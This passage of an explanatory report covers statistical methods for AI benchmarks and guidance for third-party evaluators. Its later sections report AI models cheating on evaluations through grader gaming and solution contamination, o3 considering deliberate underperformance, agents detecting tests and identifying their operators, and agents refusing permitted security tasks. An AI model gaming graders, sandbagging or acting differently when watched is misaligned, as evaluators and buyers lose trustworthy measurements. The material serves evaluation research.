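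The margins differ because one applies only to these 200 defects and the other to payroll defects in general. If the agency ran the same 200 defects again, the score would change only through chance on individual tries. If it collected 200 other payroll defects, the score could also change because the new defects might be easier or harder, and extra tries on the first 200 cannot remove that uncertainty. The table shows the effect of different designs, with both variances unchanged.

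| Items | Tries per item | Total tries | Margin, benchmark accuracy | Margin, generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 4.2 points | 6.4 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.9 points | 5.1 points |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 0.9 points | 4.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.9 points | 2.8 points |

Increasing the number of tries per defect from 5 to 20 halves the margin of error for benchmark accuracy. It reduces the margin for generalised accuracy by only 0.2 points, and that margin cannot fall below 4.8 points with 200 defects. Trying 1,000 different defects once each would reduce it to 2.8 points.

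Treating the 1,000 tries on 200 defects as 1,000 independent results is a common mistake. It gives a margin of 2.8 points, which is too wide for benchmark accuracy and far too narrow for generalised accuracy. Miller warns against it because several answers to the same question are not independent.

The agency also has to estimate the two variances from its data. The average of five tries is a noisy measure of xᵢ, so the 200 averages will vary more than the true probabilities do. In the example, their variance would be about 0.12 + 0.09/5 = 0.138, and the agency has to subtract the 0.018 of noise to recover the between-item variance. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that decompositions without such a correction are reasonably stable only when most groups have at least 20 to 30 responses.

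With one try per item, the agency cannot separate the variances. It can still use the simplest method, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by √n. According to NIST, this gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy but unnecessarily wide intervals for benchmark accuracy. For model C, the simple method would give 6.4 points for both, although 4.2 would be enough for benchmark accuracy.

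Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. In his example, a model's probabilities of answering true/false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every other becomes 0. This removes the within-item variance but triples the between-item variance from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single try stays the same, and the evaluator can no longer reduce it with more tries per question.

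### Comparing two models

Suppose a rival, model D, succeeds on 65% of its tries at the same defects, with a between-item variance of 0.13 and a within-item variance of 0.0975. Model C's 5-point lead has a margin of 2.7 points for benchmark accuracy, so model C is clearly better on these 200 defects. For generalised accuracy, the margin is 7.4 points if the agency treats the two results as unrelated, so it cannot conclude that model C would be better on payroll defects in general. NIST found that some pairs of real models may also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

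The 7.4-point margin is too wide, because both models attempted the same defects. A defect that is hard for both lowers both scores and hardly affects the gap. A paired analysis takes the difference between the models on each defect and calculates the standard error from those differences. If the correlation between the two models' success probabilities is 0.5, the margin falls to 5.6 points. At 0.7 it falls to 4.7, which is small enough to separate the models.

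The agency's earlier comparison of models A and B becomes more precise in the same way. Suppose that both models repaired 60 of the 200 defects, B alone repaired another 44, and A alone repaired another 16. The gap is still 14 points, but the interval narrows from 4–24 points to about 7–21 points. This requires no further testing if the item-level results were kept.

Repeated tries help little in estimating how well one model does in general, but with pairing they can help a lot in choosing between two similar models. With a correlation of 0.9, item difficulty nearly cancels out of the gap between C and D, and most of the remaining uncertainty is luck on individual tries. Going from one try to five then cuts the margin on the gap from 6.4 points to 3.5. Wang measured these components across many benchmarks and found that luck on individual tries typically adds more noise to paired comparisons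 than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, he estimates that two typical models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging over many tries.

The agency can work out the number of items it needs before it runs a test. Miller's formula for this is:

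n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_C/K + σ²_D/K)/δ²

Here δ is the smallest gap worth detecting, ω² is the variance across items of the difference between the two models' success probabilities, and σ²_C and σ²_D are the within-item variances of models C and D. The constants give a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size δ. With a correlation of 0.5 and a gap of 5 points, the agency would need about 510 defects with five tries each or about 980 with one try each. One try per defect takes far fewer runs (980 per model instead of 2,550), so repeating tries makes sense mainly when new defects are hard to find.

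Miller concludes from a similar calculation that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. His example mistakenly gives a variance of 1/9 instead of 1/12, and correcting it lowers the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point gap from 969 to about 730. His general point still holds, because many specialised benchmarks have far fewer questions than that.

### The generalised linear mixed model

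All the methods so far work directly with averages. NIST calls them "regression-free" and compares them with a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), which statisticians use widely in other fields but AI evaluators seldom do. A simple version for pass/fail scores is:

log(pᵢⱼ/(1 − pᵢⱼ)) = α + βⱼ − dᵢ, where dᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ²_d)

- pᵢⱼ is the probability that model j succeeds on item i in one try. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. It can take any value, so the equation never predicts a probability below 0 or above 1.
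- α is the log-odds of success for a chosen reference model on an item of average difficulty.
- βⱼ is how much better or worse model j is than the reference model. A value of 0.69 doubles the odds of success on every item.
- dᵢ is the difficulty of item i.
- σ²_d is the variance of difficulty across the population of items.

The model is "mixed" because it contains both fixed and random effects. βⱼ is a fixed effect because the evaluator wants to know about these particular AI models, while dᵢ is a random effect because the evaluator treats the items as draws from a larger population.

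The choice of what to treat as random determines how far a result can generalise. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) describes a test in which several language models answered yes/no questions about 200 research papers. The analysis used a fixed effect for each question and a random effect for each paper, so its conclusions can extend to similar papers, but only for the same questions. The agency wants conclusions about future defects, so it should treat defects as random.

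To get generalised accuracy from a fitted GLMM, the evaluator has to average the predicted probabilities over the distribution of item difficulty. For example, if α is 1 and items are split equally among difficulties of −2, 0 and 2, the reference model succeeds on 95%, 73% and 27% of them respectively, an average of 65%. Reporting the 73% for an item of average difficulty would overstate the model's generalised accuracy by eight percentage points.

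Treating difficulty as random also guards against reading too much into a few tries. If model C repairs a defect on all five tries, the raw estimate of its success rate on that defect is 100%. But a model with a 70% chance of success on each try would do the same about one time in six (0.7⁵ = 0.17). The GLMM moves the estimate part of the way towards what is typical for the other items, and further when there are fewer tries. Statisticians call this partial pooling. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes HiBayES, a Bayesian framework that also uses partial pooling but gives a full probability distribution for each quantity instead of a single estimate with an interval.

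### Findings from simulated data and 22 models

Keller and colleagues tested the approach first on simulated data and then on 22 frontier language models, which they accessed through the developers' APIs. They used three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual general knowledge).

On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods gave similar accuracy estimates but intervals of different widths. For benchmark accuracy, the simple method gave much wider intervals than the regression-free method that uses repeated tries. For generalised accuracy, the simple method gave the widest intervals, followed by the regression-free method and then the GLMM.

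A narrower interval is an improvement only if it still contains the true value as often as it should. The simulation is the stronger evidence on this point because the researchers set the true accuracy and could check each method's intervals against it. A real model's accuracy on every possible question like those in GPQA-Diamond is unknown, so the results from the 22 models show that GLMM intervals are narrower in practice, but not that they are reliable.

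The GLMM also produces a difficulty estimate for every question. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. Questions labelled hard undergraduate, hard graduate and expert level all had about the same median estimated difficulty. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

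This matters to anyone who picks test items by human judgement. If the agency's programmers sorted its defects into "easy" and "hard" and tested a model only on the hard ones, the test might be no harder for the model than the full set. Difficulty estimates can also show which items to inspect by hand. For example, when strong models all fail to repair a defect that weaker ones repair, the regression test may be faulty.

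The variance decomposition shows how much of the variation in models' results comes from differences between questions and how much comes from repeated tries at the same question. NIST gives the example of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. In "Penguins in a Table", models answer word problems about simple tables, and in "Formal Fallacies", they decide whether logical arguments are valid. The models were more likely on the logic task to get the same question right on one try and wrong on the next, while their performance on the table task varied more from question to question.

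An evaluator should respond to these two patterns differently. An accuracy of 83% corresponds to a total variance of about 0.14. If 0.12 of that is variance between items, as it might be for a task like the table questions, going from one try per item to five reduces the variance of the generalised accuracy estimate by only about 12%. If only 0.04 is between items, the reduction is about 57%. These splits are invented, but an evaluator can estimate the real ones from a small pilot and then decide whether to add more items or more tries.

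### Items that are not a random sample

The interval for generalised accuracy assumes that the items are a random sample from a population, which is rarely true. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review in which 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, meaning they used the items that were easiest to get.

The agency's set of already fixed defects is a convenience sample too. If fixed defects make up 80% of all payroll defects, and model B repairs 52% of them but only 20% of the rest, its true rate on the full queue is 0.8 × 0.52 + 0.2 × 0.20, or about 46%. If the agency tested model B on 10,000 fixed defects, it would report 52% with a margin of error of one point, and that interval would not include the true rate. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) relates such errors to what the statistician Xiao-Li Meng calls the Big Data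 Paradox, in which more data makes people surer of a wrong answer.

The same paper argues that evaluators should use probability sampling, since they control which tasks a model attempts. The agency could list every defect in its tracking system, fixed or not, and draw 200 at random. It would then have to write tests for the unfixed ones, which would be expensive, but the interval would apply to the full set of defects in the system.

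NIST's definition reduces the problem but does not solve it. Generalised accuracy refers to items "similar to those in the benchmark", so strictly it does not cover the full queue. NIST calls it a reasonable measure when evaluators want to treat the items as representative, and asks them to disclose their assumptions. But a disclosed assumption can still be false, and readers can take "similar items" to mean whatever population they care about. An evaluator should describe the population in words, for example "payroll defects that our programmers fixed between 2020 and 2025".

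Items may also come in groups. If ten of the defects come from one module of the payroll system, a model that understands that module may repair them all. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measures the effect of grouping on GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark that generates many variants of each problem from a template. The study repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and checked how often an ordinary 95% interval contained the true score. It did so 99% of the time when each problem came from a different template, but only 51% of the time when the set had ten variants from each of ten templates, because the spread of scores more than tripled while the interval stayed about as wide.

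The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (V − 1)ρ, where V is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between scores in the same group. If the agency's 200 defects come from 20 modules, ten from each, and ρ is 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1.9, and the margin for model C's generalised accuracy rises from 5.1 to 7.1 points.

Results on related tasks may be less correlated in software repair than in mathematics templates. Qiu also studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from 12 code repositories, and found that a typical system's results on tasks from the same repository were only weakly correlated (about 0.03). Even this weak correlation meant that 40 tasks from two repositories gave only as much precision as about 26 tasks chosen at random.

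An evaluator can account for groups of test items in a GLMM by adding another random effect. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) uses one random effect for 428 test items and another for the nine subtests they belong to. But accounting for groups works only if there are enough of them. When Qiu took all 40 tasks from a single repository and calculated an interval by resampling whole repositories, the interval never contained the true score, because there was only one repository to resample.

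### Misspecified models and small benchmarks

The equation above gives each item a single difficulty for all models. That assumption is wrong if, for example, model C often fails date calculations that other models usually get right. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) divides up the variance in a set of reasoning tests and finds that interactions between systems and individual items are among the largest components. An evaluator can add a term for these interactions, but estimating it takes more data.

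Item difficulties may also not follow a normal distribution. If a model has memorised some answers, the items may form two clusters, one very easy and one spread over the usual range of difficulty. NIST accepts that GLMMs need more assumptions than regression-free methods and claims their advantage only "when well specified". It adds that GLMMs offer some ways to check the assumptions, which can also expose faults in the benchmark. For example, the agency could plot the estimated difficulties and look for two clusters. Such checks are less reliable with few AI models, and *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) notes that AI benchmarks often have many items but data from relatively few models.

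CAISI's own evaluations use methods related to those in NIST AI 800-3. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) reports that CAISI has combined item-response modelling, a close relative of the generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), with fixed agent set-ups and token budgets. Costa also cites simulation evidence that item and ranking estimates can become unstable when the sample of AI models is small, clustered or non-normal. An evaluator who uses a GLMM should therefore also report the regression-free interval. If the two methods' accuracy estimates differ noticeably, the GLMM is probably misspecified.

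The simpler formulas are also unreliable on small benchmarks. Multiplying a standard error by 1.96 to get a 95% confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results are approximately normal. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) finds that such intervals are usually much too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. For example, if a model passes all 20 items on a benchmark, its standard error is zero and the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while an exact calculation gives a lower limit of about 83%.

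Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, points out that Keller and colleagues analyse only pass/fail data. He also reports their caution that any frequentist method, including ordinary confidence intervals, is of limited use on very small benchmarks. His software does not calculate statistics for fewer than 15 items, which seems a sensible minimum.

Arawjo is more worried about scores that come from a judge model. Suppose a judge passes 60% of 1,000 answers, which gives an ordinary interval of 57% to 63%. On another 100 answers, the judge passes 61 and human markers pass 55. The judge's pass rate is therefore about 6 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 54%, outside the original interval. If the judge and the markers disagreed on ten of the 100 answers, the margin of error on the corrected estimate is about 7 points, mostly because people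 marked only 100 answers. This correction is a simple form of prediction-powered inference. It is still needed when the judge and markers agree closely. For many measures of agreement, Arawjo found that the risk of a false finding was greatest when agreement was "almost perfect".

### Uncertainty that the interval leaves out

All these intervals apply only to the test settings used. Averaging over more items, tries or prompt wordings reduces the variance from each. But *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that averaging does not reduce the effect of a fixed choice, such as the temperature or the scoring method. If model C repairs 70% of defects with one token budget and 61% with a smaller one, the 5.1-point margin around the 70% does not cover the difference. The agency should run the test under both budgets and report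 both results.

An interval also does not measure construct validity. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself. Suppose that one in ten of model C's successful repairs passes the regression test but breaks another part of the payroll system. Its rate of sound repairs is then 63%, not 70%. Testing another 10,000 defects in the same way would shrink the margin to less than one point, but the interval would still be centered near 70%. To find the error, the agency would need programmers to examine a random sample of the repairs.

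## The International Network's guide for third-party evaluators

An agency that lacks testing staff may hire an outside firm to evaluate a model. The guide for such firms is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The document is undated, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced it in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) on 23 July 2026, around the time of a Network meeting in Seoul. It is the Network's first best practice document, and AISI had announced no successor by mid-November. The UK has coordinated the Network since December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

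### From the February statement to the July guide

The guide grew out of a shorter list, AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which went online on 12 February 2026, a day before NIST's notice about it. Members agreed that evaluators should:

- state the objective before testing;
- describe their methods and choices so that others can repeat the work;
- match elicitation to the objective, which may be best-case performance or ordinary use;
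- check quality, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are short;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the headline findings clear to non-specialists;
- strengthen validity, for example with estimates of uncertainty and realistic test conditions;
- consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently across them.

The guide turns the first four points into procedures. It gives no advice on testing in several languages. It also explicitly leaves out the interpretation of results, so a firm that has to explain a score to a procurement board will get little help from it.

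The February statement also listed five open questions, and members have since published posts on most of them. France's institute wrote about what to prioritise when resources are limited. It recommends working out which decision the evaluation will inform and what result would change that decision, then starting with light tests. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems as well as models. Canada's institute wrote about disclosure in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED). That post also refers to one by the EU AI Office's safety unit on the risks that an evaluation tests for. No post is devoted to the remaining question, how flexible report templates should be.

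### What the guide leaves out

The Network limits the guide to existing automated evaluations, mostly capability tests with multiple-choice or open-ended answers. The guide does not cover building new benchmarks, attacks on a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, tests of how a model tends to behave, or assessments that need a domain expert.

The exclusion of agents matters most because software repair and many other practical tests use them. The agency's test on 200 payroll defects falls outside the formal scope, although the Network notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. The International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a joint exercise by members, led by the UK, Singapore and Japan, on agents that might leak sensitive information, commit fraud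 or attack computer systems. AISI expects the Network's next practices to focus on agents.

### Capability elicitation

The guide adds most to NIST AI 800-2 on capability elicitation. Suppose the agency wants a model to answer staff questions about pay rules, and the firm it hires already has 300 such questions. The model gets 55% right with the firm's first prompt and 70% with clearer instructions. The Network advises eliciting the level of performance the objective calls for, which need not be the maximum. If staff will type their questions without training, the firm should test the model with prompts like theirs. If a security agency wants to know what a skilled attacker could get out of a model, the firm should put more effort into elicitation.

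AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) addresses the second kind of question. It lists techniques such as using prompts that break a task into parts, giving the model access to tools, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

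The protocol is a checklist for running such experiments properly. Researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study and keep test data from leaking into the tuning. They report failed techniques as well as successful ones, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. AISI also uses elicitation to represent different attackers, since a novice with one chat window cannot build what a well-funded group can. It treats good prompt writing as a set of evolving norms.

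### Splitting the test items

Elicitation can make a score too high. Suppose the firm tries ten wordings of its prompt on 220 questions, and each wording would score 70% in the long run. Their scores will still differ by luck. If two wordings' results on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the best of the ten will score about 73% on average. A firm that reports this figure overstates the model's score by about three points.

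The remedy is to choose the wording on one set of questions and report its score on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls the failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends three sets:

| Set | Suggested size | Of 300 questions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2–5 items | 5 | Trying things by hand and reading the answers closely |
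| Tuning | 70–80% | 220 | Comparing prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 20–30% | 75 | Producing the reported score once tuning is over |

The tuning and evaluation sets must not overlap, and evaluators should not look at the evaluation set while they tune. If the firm scores the 75 evaluation questions, dislikes the result and adjusts the prompt, those questions have become tuning questions. Writing down the final settings and the planned analysis beforehand, known as preregistration, guards against this. The guide's glossary describes preregistration as best practice for AI evaluations, but no recommendation in the main text mentions it.

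Separate items are also not always independent. If the 300 questions consist of ten variants of each of 30 originals, a random split will put variants of the same original in both the tuning and evaluation sets. The firm should instead put all variants of an original in the same set.

Splitting the questions makes the estimate less precise. At 70% accuracy, the simple 95% margin is 5.2 points on all 300 questions and 10.4 points on the 75 in the evaluation set, because using a quarter of the questions doubles the margin. The firm could only tell the agency that the model would answer about 60% to 80% of such questions correctly. Repeated tries would recover little of the lost precision. With the variances used earlier for model C, five tries per question would cut the margin to 8.4 points, and no number of tries would bring it below 7.8.

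The firm could reverse the shares, tuning on 75 questions and reporting on 220. The margin on the final score would fall to 6.1 points, but the margin on a comparison between two wordings would rise from 6.1 points to 10.4, again assuming a correlation of 0.5. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the size of the gains the firm hopes to find. If the first prompt scored 55% because the model answered in a format the grader could not read, 75 questions are enough to detect the 15-point improvement. If software is comparing hundreds of wordings that differ by a point or two, even 220 questions are too few to tell them apart.

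The reversed shares seem better than the suggested ones for a set of this size and for tuning by hand. The guide allows for this in a footnote, which describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and explains that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is what typically matters. With 3,000 questions, for example, the firm could tune on 220 and keep 2,775 for the evaluation, which gives a margin of 1.7 points. Keeping only 25% for the evaluation would widen the margin to 3.3 points and leave over 2,000 tuning questions the firm may not need.

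A firm that tunes with software can also use cross-fitting. It divides the 300 questions into four groups of 75, tunes on three groups and scores the fourth, then repeats this until each group has been scored once. Every question then counts toward the score without having been used to tune the prompt it was tested with, and the margin returns to about 5 points. However, the firm has to tune four times, and the score reflects the tuning method more than any single prompt. Cross-fitting also fails when people do the tuning, because they can't forget the questions they have already seen.

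### Settings and versions to record

The firm has to record its final settings and the ones it tried and discarded, with reasons, so readers can see how much effort went into the result. If the firm tried 40 prompts on model C and two on its rival, model C's lead may come from the extra prompt testing. The Network singles out four groups of settings.

- **Sampling.** Besides temperature, the settings are top_p and top_k, which limit the tokens the model can choose from. Setting the temperature to zero does not make a test exactly repeatable, because the way a provider groups requests together can still change the output.
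- **Reasoning effort.** How much a model gains from more reasoning depends on the subject. Work that AISI published in mid-2026 found that raising the compute limit on agents changed their measured capability and even how fast the frontier appeared to move.
- **Provider.** Two companies may serve the same open model differently. One may accept shorter inputs or store the model's weights at lower precision to save memory, a practice called quantisation.
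- **Safeguards.** A model that refuses dangerous requests will score low on a test of dangerous knowledge. The evaluator should state whether the safeguards were on and why, and document any attempt to get round them, including the methods used and their effects.

The last item conflicts with publishing everything. ISED recommends openness by default but warns that the public could use a full account of successful attacks as instructions. It suggests sharing the details only with parties such as the developer or a government institute, and giving everyone else a general description. The firm therefore needs a complete private record and a shorter public report.

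The Network also recommends giving evaluation code version numbers such as 1.0.0, in which the first number changes with a significant redesign, the second with an addition or adjustment, and the third with a bug fix. Each result should carry the version and the commit hash, an identifier for the exact state of the code. This makes results traceable, but version numbers don't reliably show how much a change affects scores. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a scoring bug in a benchmark called HCAST that led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance, and fixing such a bug would change only the third number. After any change to the scoring, the firm should rescore its old answers and report the difference.

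### Checking the grader

The pay questions have open-ended answers, so the firm uses a judge model to mark them. The Network asks evaluators to decide deliberately whether to automate grading, because automation can draw them towards testing whatever a machine can score. A program can easily check whether an answer names the right pay rule, but the agency cares whether a clerk who followed the answer would pay the right amount, which is harder to check.

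When evaluators use a judge, they should compare its marks with human marks on a representative sample. They can also use several judges or rubrics and measure how well these agree. The sample has to include answers from every model under test, since the judge may mark some models more leniently than others. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) notes that judges can prefer longer answers and sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. If two models both answer 70% of the questions correctly, but the judge passes 76% of the wordy model's answers and 71% of the other's, the evaluator would report a five-point gap that the judge created. Human marks on only the second model's answers would probably not reveal the problem, because the judge's pass rate for that model is only one point too high.

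Human marks can also be wrong. One careful marker may be enough for an objective question, such as whether an answer gives the right figure. Dubois and colleagues recommend several markers for tone or harmfulness, because people disagree about these. Ideally, the markers should not know the judge's verdict or the result the researchers hope for. If the firm changes the judge model, it has to repeat the whole check, because another model may apply the same rubric differently.

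### What the logs show

A log records what went into a model, what came out and what happened in between. The Network recommends keeping complete logs of both the tested model and the judge, with labels that separate debugging runs from final ones. It also recommends starting with small runs and reading their logs before paying for the full test.

Kirgis and colleagues make the strongest case for this work. They read hundreds of logs from agent benchmarks and compared their findings with reports from AISI, CAISI and private evaluators. They argue that a buyer who relies on a score assumes that it reflects the model's capability, that the capability will carry over to real work, and that the model will work safely. A pass or fail mark cannot confirm any of these assumptions.

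Their examples show that evaluations can both understate and overstate what agents can do. In some evaluations, faulty tool calls accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and adding a missing tool often improved performance by over 10%. But software maintainers would have rejected half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests. In their own case study, the researchers measured how often agents completed τ-bench's airline tasks on all five of five tries. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused evaluators to understate this figure by nearly 50%. The same problem could also affect the proposal by Princeton's researchers that NIST require this kind of reliability, because a faulty task can make a consistent agent look unreliable.

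Kirgis and colleagues defend spending money on log analysis rather than on better benchmarks. They argue that benchmark designers cannot foresee every loophole, and that some risks leave no trace in the outcome. They describe a case in which o3's reasoning included the option of deliberately underperforming on a capability test, but its final answer was honest and matched that of a model whose reasoning had never included that option. Their argument is persuasive for agents, which may take thousands of steps. Multiple-choice questions produce much less text to read, so a small sample of logs is usually enough.

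#### Task faults, refusals and degraded serving

Faulty tasks are often the easiest problem to find, because several good models will tend to fail the same task in the same way if the answer key is wrong or an instruction has two reasonable meanings.

Handling refusals takes more judgement. Suppose the model answers 48 of the 75 evaluation questions correctly, gets 18 wrong and refuses 9. It scores 64% overall and 73% on the questions it tried. The agency will encounter refusals in daily use, so 64% is the relevant figure for its purchase. A researcher who wants to measure the model's knowledge should start with the 73%, but the refused questions may have been harder. Some refusals are also hard to detect because the model stops making progress without explaining why.

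Degraded serving means the evaluator is testing a damaged copy of the model, perhaps because of heavy quantisation or a fault in the software that runs it. The Network advises evaluators to compare results on the exploratory set with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. But the exploratory set has only two to five items. An undamaged model with 70% accuracy gets at least three of five questions right 84% of the time, and a damaged one with 50% accuracy does so half the time. Five items may be enough to reveal garbled text, but the firm needs the tuning set, or a public benchmark with published scores, to detect a moderate loss of quality.

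### The joint paper on log analysis

People cannot read every log of a large test, so evaluators use scanners, which are programs or language models that search logs for a particular pattern. The guide refers readers to Dubois and colleagues for the details. Their team included staff from AISI, CAISI, the evaluation organisation METR, RAND and two universities. The paper sets out seven steps:

1. Define the purpose.
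2. Organise the logs in a database.
3. Explore the logs, partly by hand.
4. Turn the general question into one with signals that a scanner can detect.
5. Build the scanner.
6. Validate it against human labels.
7. Use the results.

In their worked example, the researchers ran agents ten times on each of the 40 security challenges in the Cybench benchmark, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Performance was unexpectedly low. When they read some of the weaker attempts, they found agents that declined key steps as too dangerous or gave up halfway. They first searched for refusals using words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but this missed many because models phrase refusals differently.

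They then had a language model, the scanner, sort each log into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (the agent avoids the task without openly refusing) and critical refusal (it never attempts the task). In early trials the scanner sometimes carried on with the security task instead of classifying the log, so the researchers clarified its instructions. They recommend asking any scanner to give an explanation before its verdict and to cite the relevant passage, because scanners sometimes report things that are not in the log.

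The scanner agreed with human labels on 99.0% of cases across the four categories. It reached an F1 score of 0.998 on the simpler task of detecting whether there was any refusal. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged logs that really contain a refusal) with recall (the share of real refusals that the scanner flags). F1 is more informative than accuracy when the behaviour is rare. For example, if 20 of 400 logs contain a refusal and a scanner flags 25 logs, 18 of them correctly, its accuracy is about 98%, but its precision is only 72%, its recall is 90% and its F1 score is 0.80.

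The 0.998 probably overstates what other evaluators should expect. Only one researcher labelled the logs, which the team justified by saying that refusals are relatively objective. The paper also names GPT-5 as the scanner in one sentence and Claude Sonnet 4 in the next, so readers cannot tell which model produced the score. After seeing the results, the researchers improved their definition of indirect refusal and ran the scanner again on the same labelled logs. Any score from that second run could be inflated by overfitting, which separate tuning and evaluation sets are meant to prevent.

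The team says it is still unknown how many labelled logs a validation needs, how much worse scanners perform on long logs, and how best to detect abstract behaviour. It followed earlier work in using 25% of its dataset for validation.

### Cheating in agent evaluations

The most damaging problem an evaluator can find in a log is that the model passed a task without doing it. NIST published CAISI's report on this in late 2025. CAISI says a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or understood that it was doing something wrong. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* explains that the evaluator's intent is what matters for a measurement. Cheating also makes comparisons unfair, because a model that keeps to the spirit of the task scores lower than one that does not.

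CAISI distinguishes two classes. In solution contamination, the model gets hold of information that reveals the answer. This can happen with questions written after the model's training ended, so it is separate from contamination of the training data. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the automatic scoring without solving the problem. CAISI built a scanner and searched the logs of its past evaluations for both. The summary on NIST's website gives the share of logs in which cheating succeeded:

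| Benchmark | Class | Share of logs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security challenges) | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known vulnerabilities) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These rates pool several models, but the cheating was unevenly distributed among them. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found five cases of grader gaming among five models that had each attempted 498 tasks. All five cases came from OpenAI's o4-mini and raised its score by up to one percentage point. OpenAI's o3 accounted for both cases of solution contamination, which raised its score by up to 0.4 points. CAISI found no successful cheating by the other three models. Differences this small can change which of two closely matched models ranks higher. On CVE-Bench,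 which had only 15 tasks, several models exploited the same few faulty tasks, so repairing those should prevent much of the cheating.

The figures are minimums because people confirmed every successful case the scanner found, but the scanner may have missed others. An evaluator can estimate how many it missed by also checking some of the logs it did not flag. Suppose a scanner flags 50 of 5,000 logs and people confirm 45. They also read 200 of the 4,950 unflagged logs and find two more cases. This suggests the scanner missed about 50 cases, more than it found, although with a sample of 200 the number could be from about 6 to 177.

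Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. On Cybench, every model that CAISI examined tried at least once to guess an answer without solving the challenge, and some did so in most of their attempts, but none of the guesses worked. The low success rates in the table are therefore partly due to the benchmarks' defences and may rise as models improve. CAISI also cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who wrote impossible versions of common benchmarks, which a model can pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

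CAISI's logs came from models no newer than GPT-5. On 21 July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The 2025 rates may not hold for current models.

The Network advises evaluators to turn off internet access where a task does not need it, isolate the test environment and scan the logs. It does not specify how to score a task on which the model cheated. Suppose an agent passes 52 of 75 tasks and the logs show that it cheated on four of those 52. Counting the four as failures gives 64%, which may be too low because the agent might have solved some of them without cheating. Counting them as passes gives 69%, which may be too high. The evaluator should close the loophole and run the four tasks again, or report both figures if it cannot.

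### Signs that a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because something in its input suggests it is being tested. This threatens external validity, since the agency's staff will not give it the same clues. Evaluators can leave such clues by accident. Dubois and colleagues report that in the AgentHarm benchmark, error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which researchers noticed only later. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators, despite AISI's countermeasures.

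The Network asks evaluators to report any case where a model mentions that it may be in a test, and to discuss how this could affect the result. A lack of mentions proves little, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and nobody yet has an established way to measure this. Mentions are also hard to count, because a scanner that searches for words such as "test" and "scenario" will flag a lot of ordinary programming work. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the rate in evaluations with the rate in real use. If a scanner flags 12% of the firm's test logs and 9% of logs from the agency's ordinary work, at most a small part of the 12% is likely to be due to the test itself.

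## NIST's draft on measuring how much AI helps people do a task

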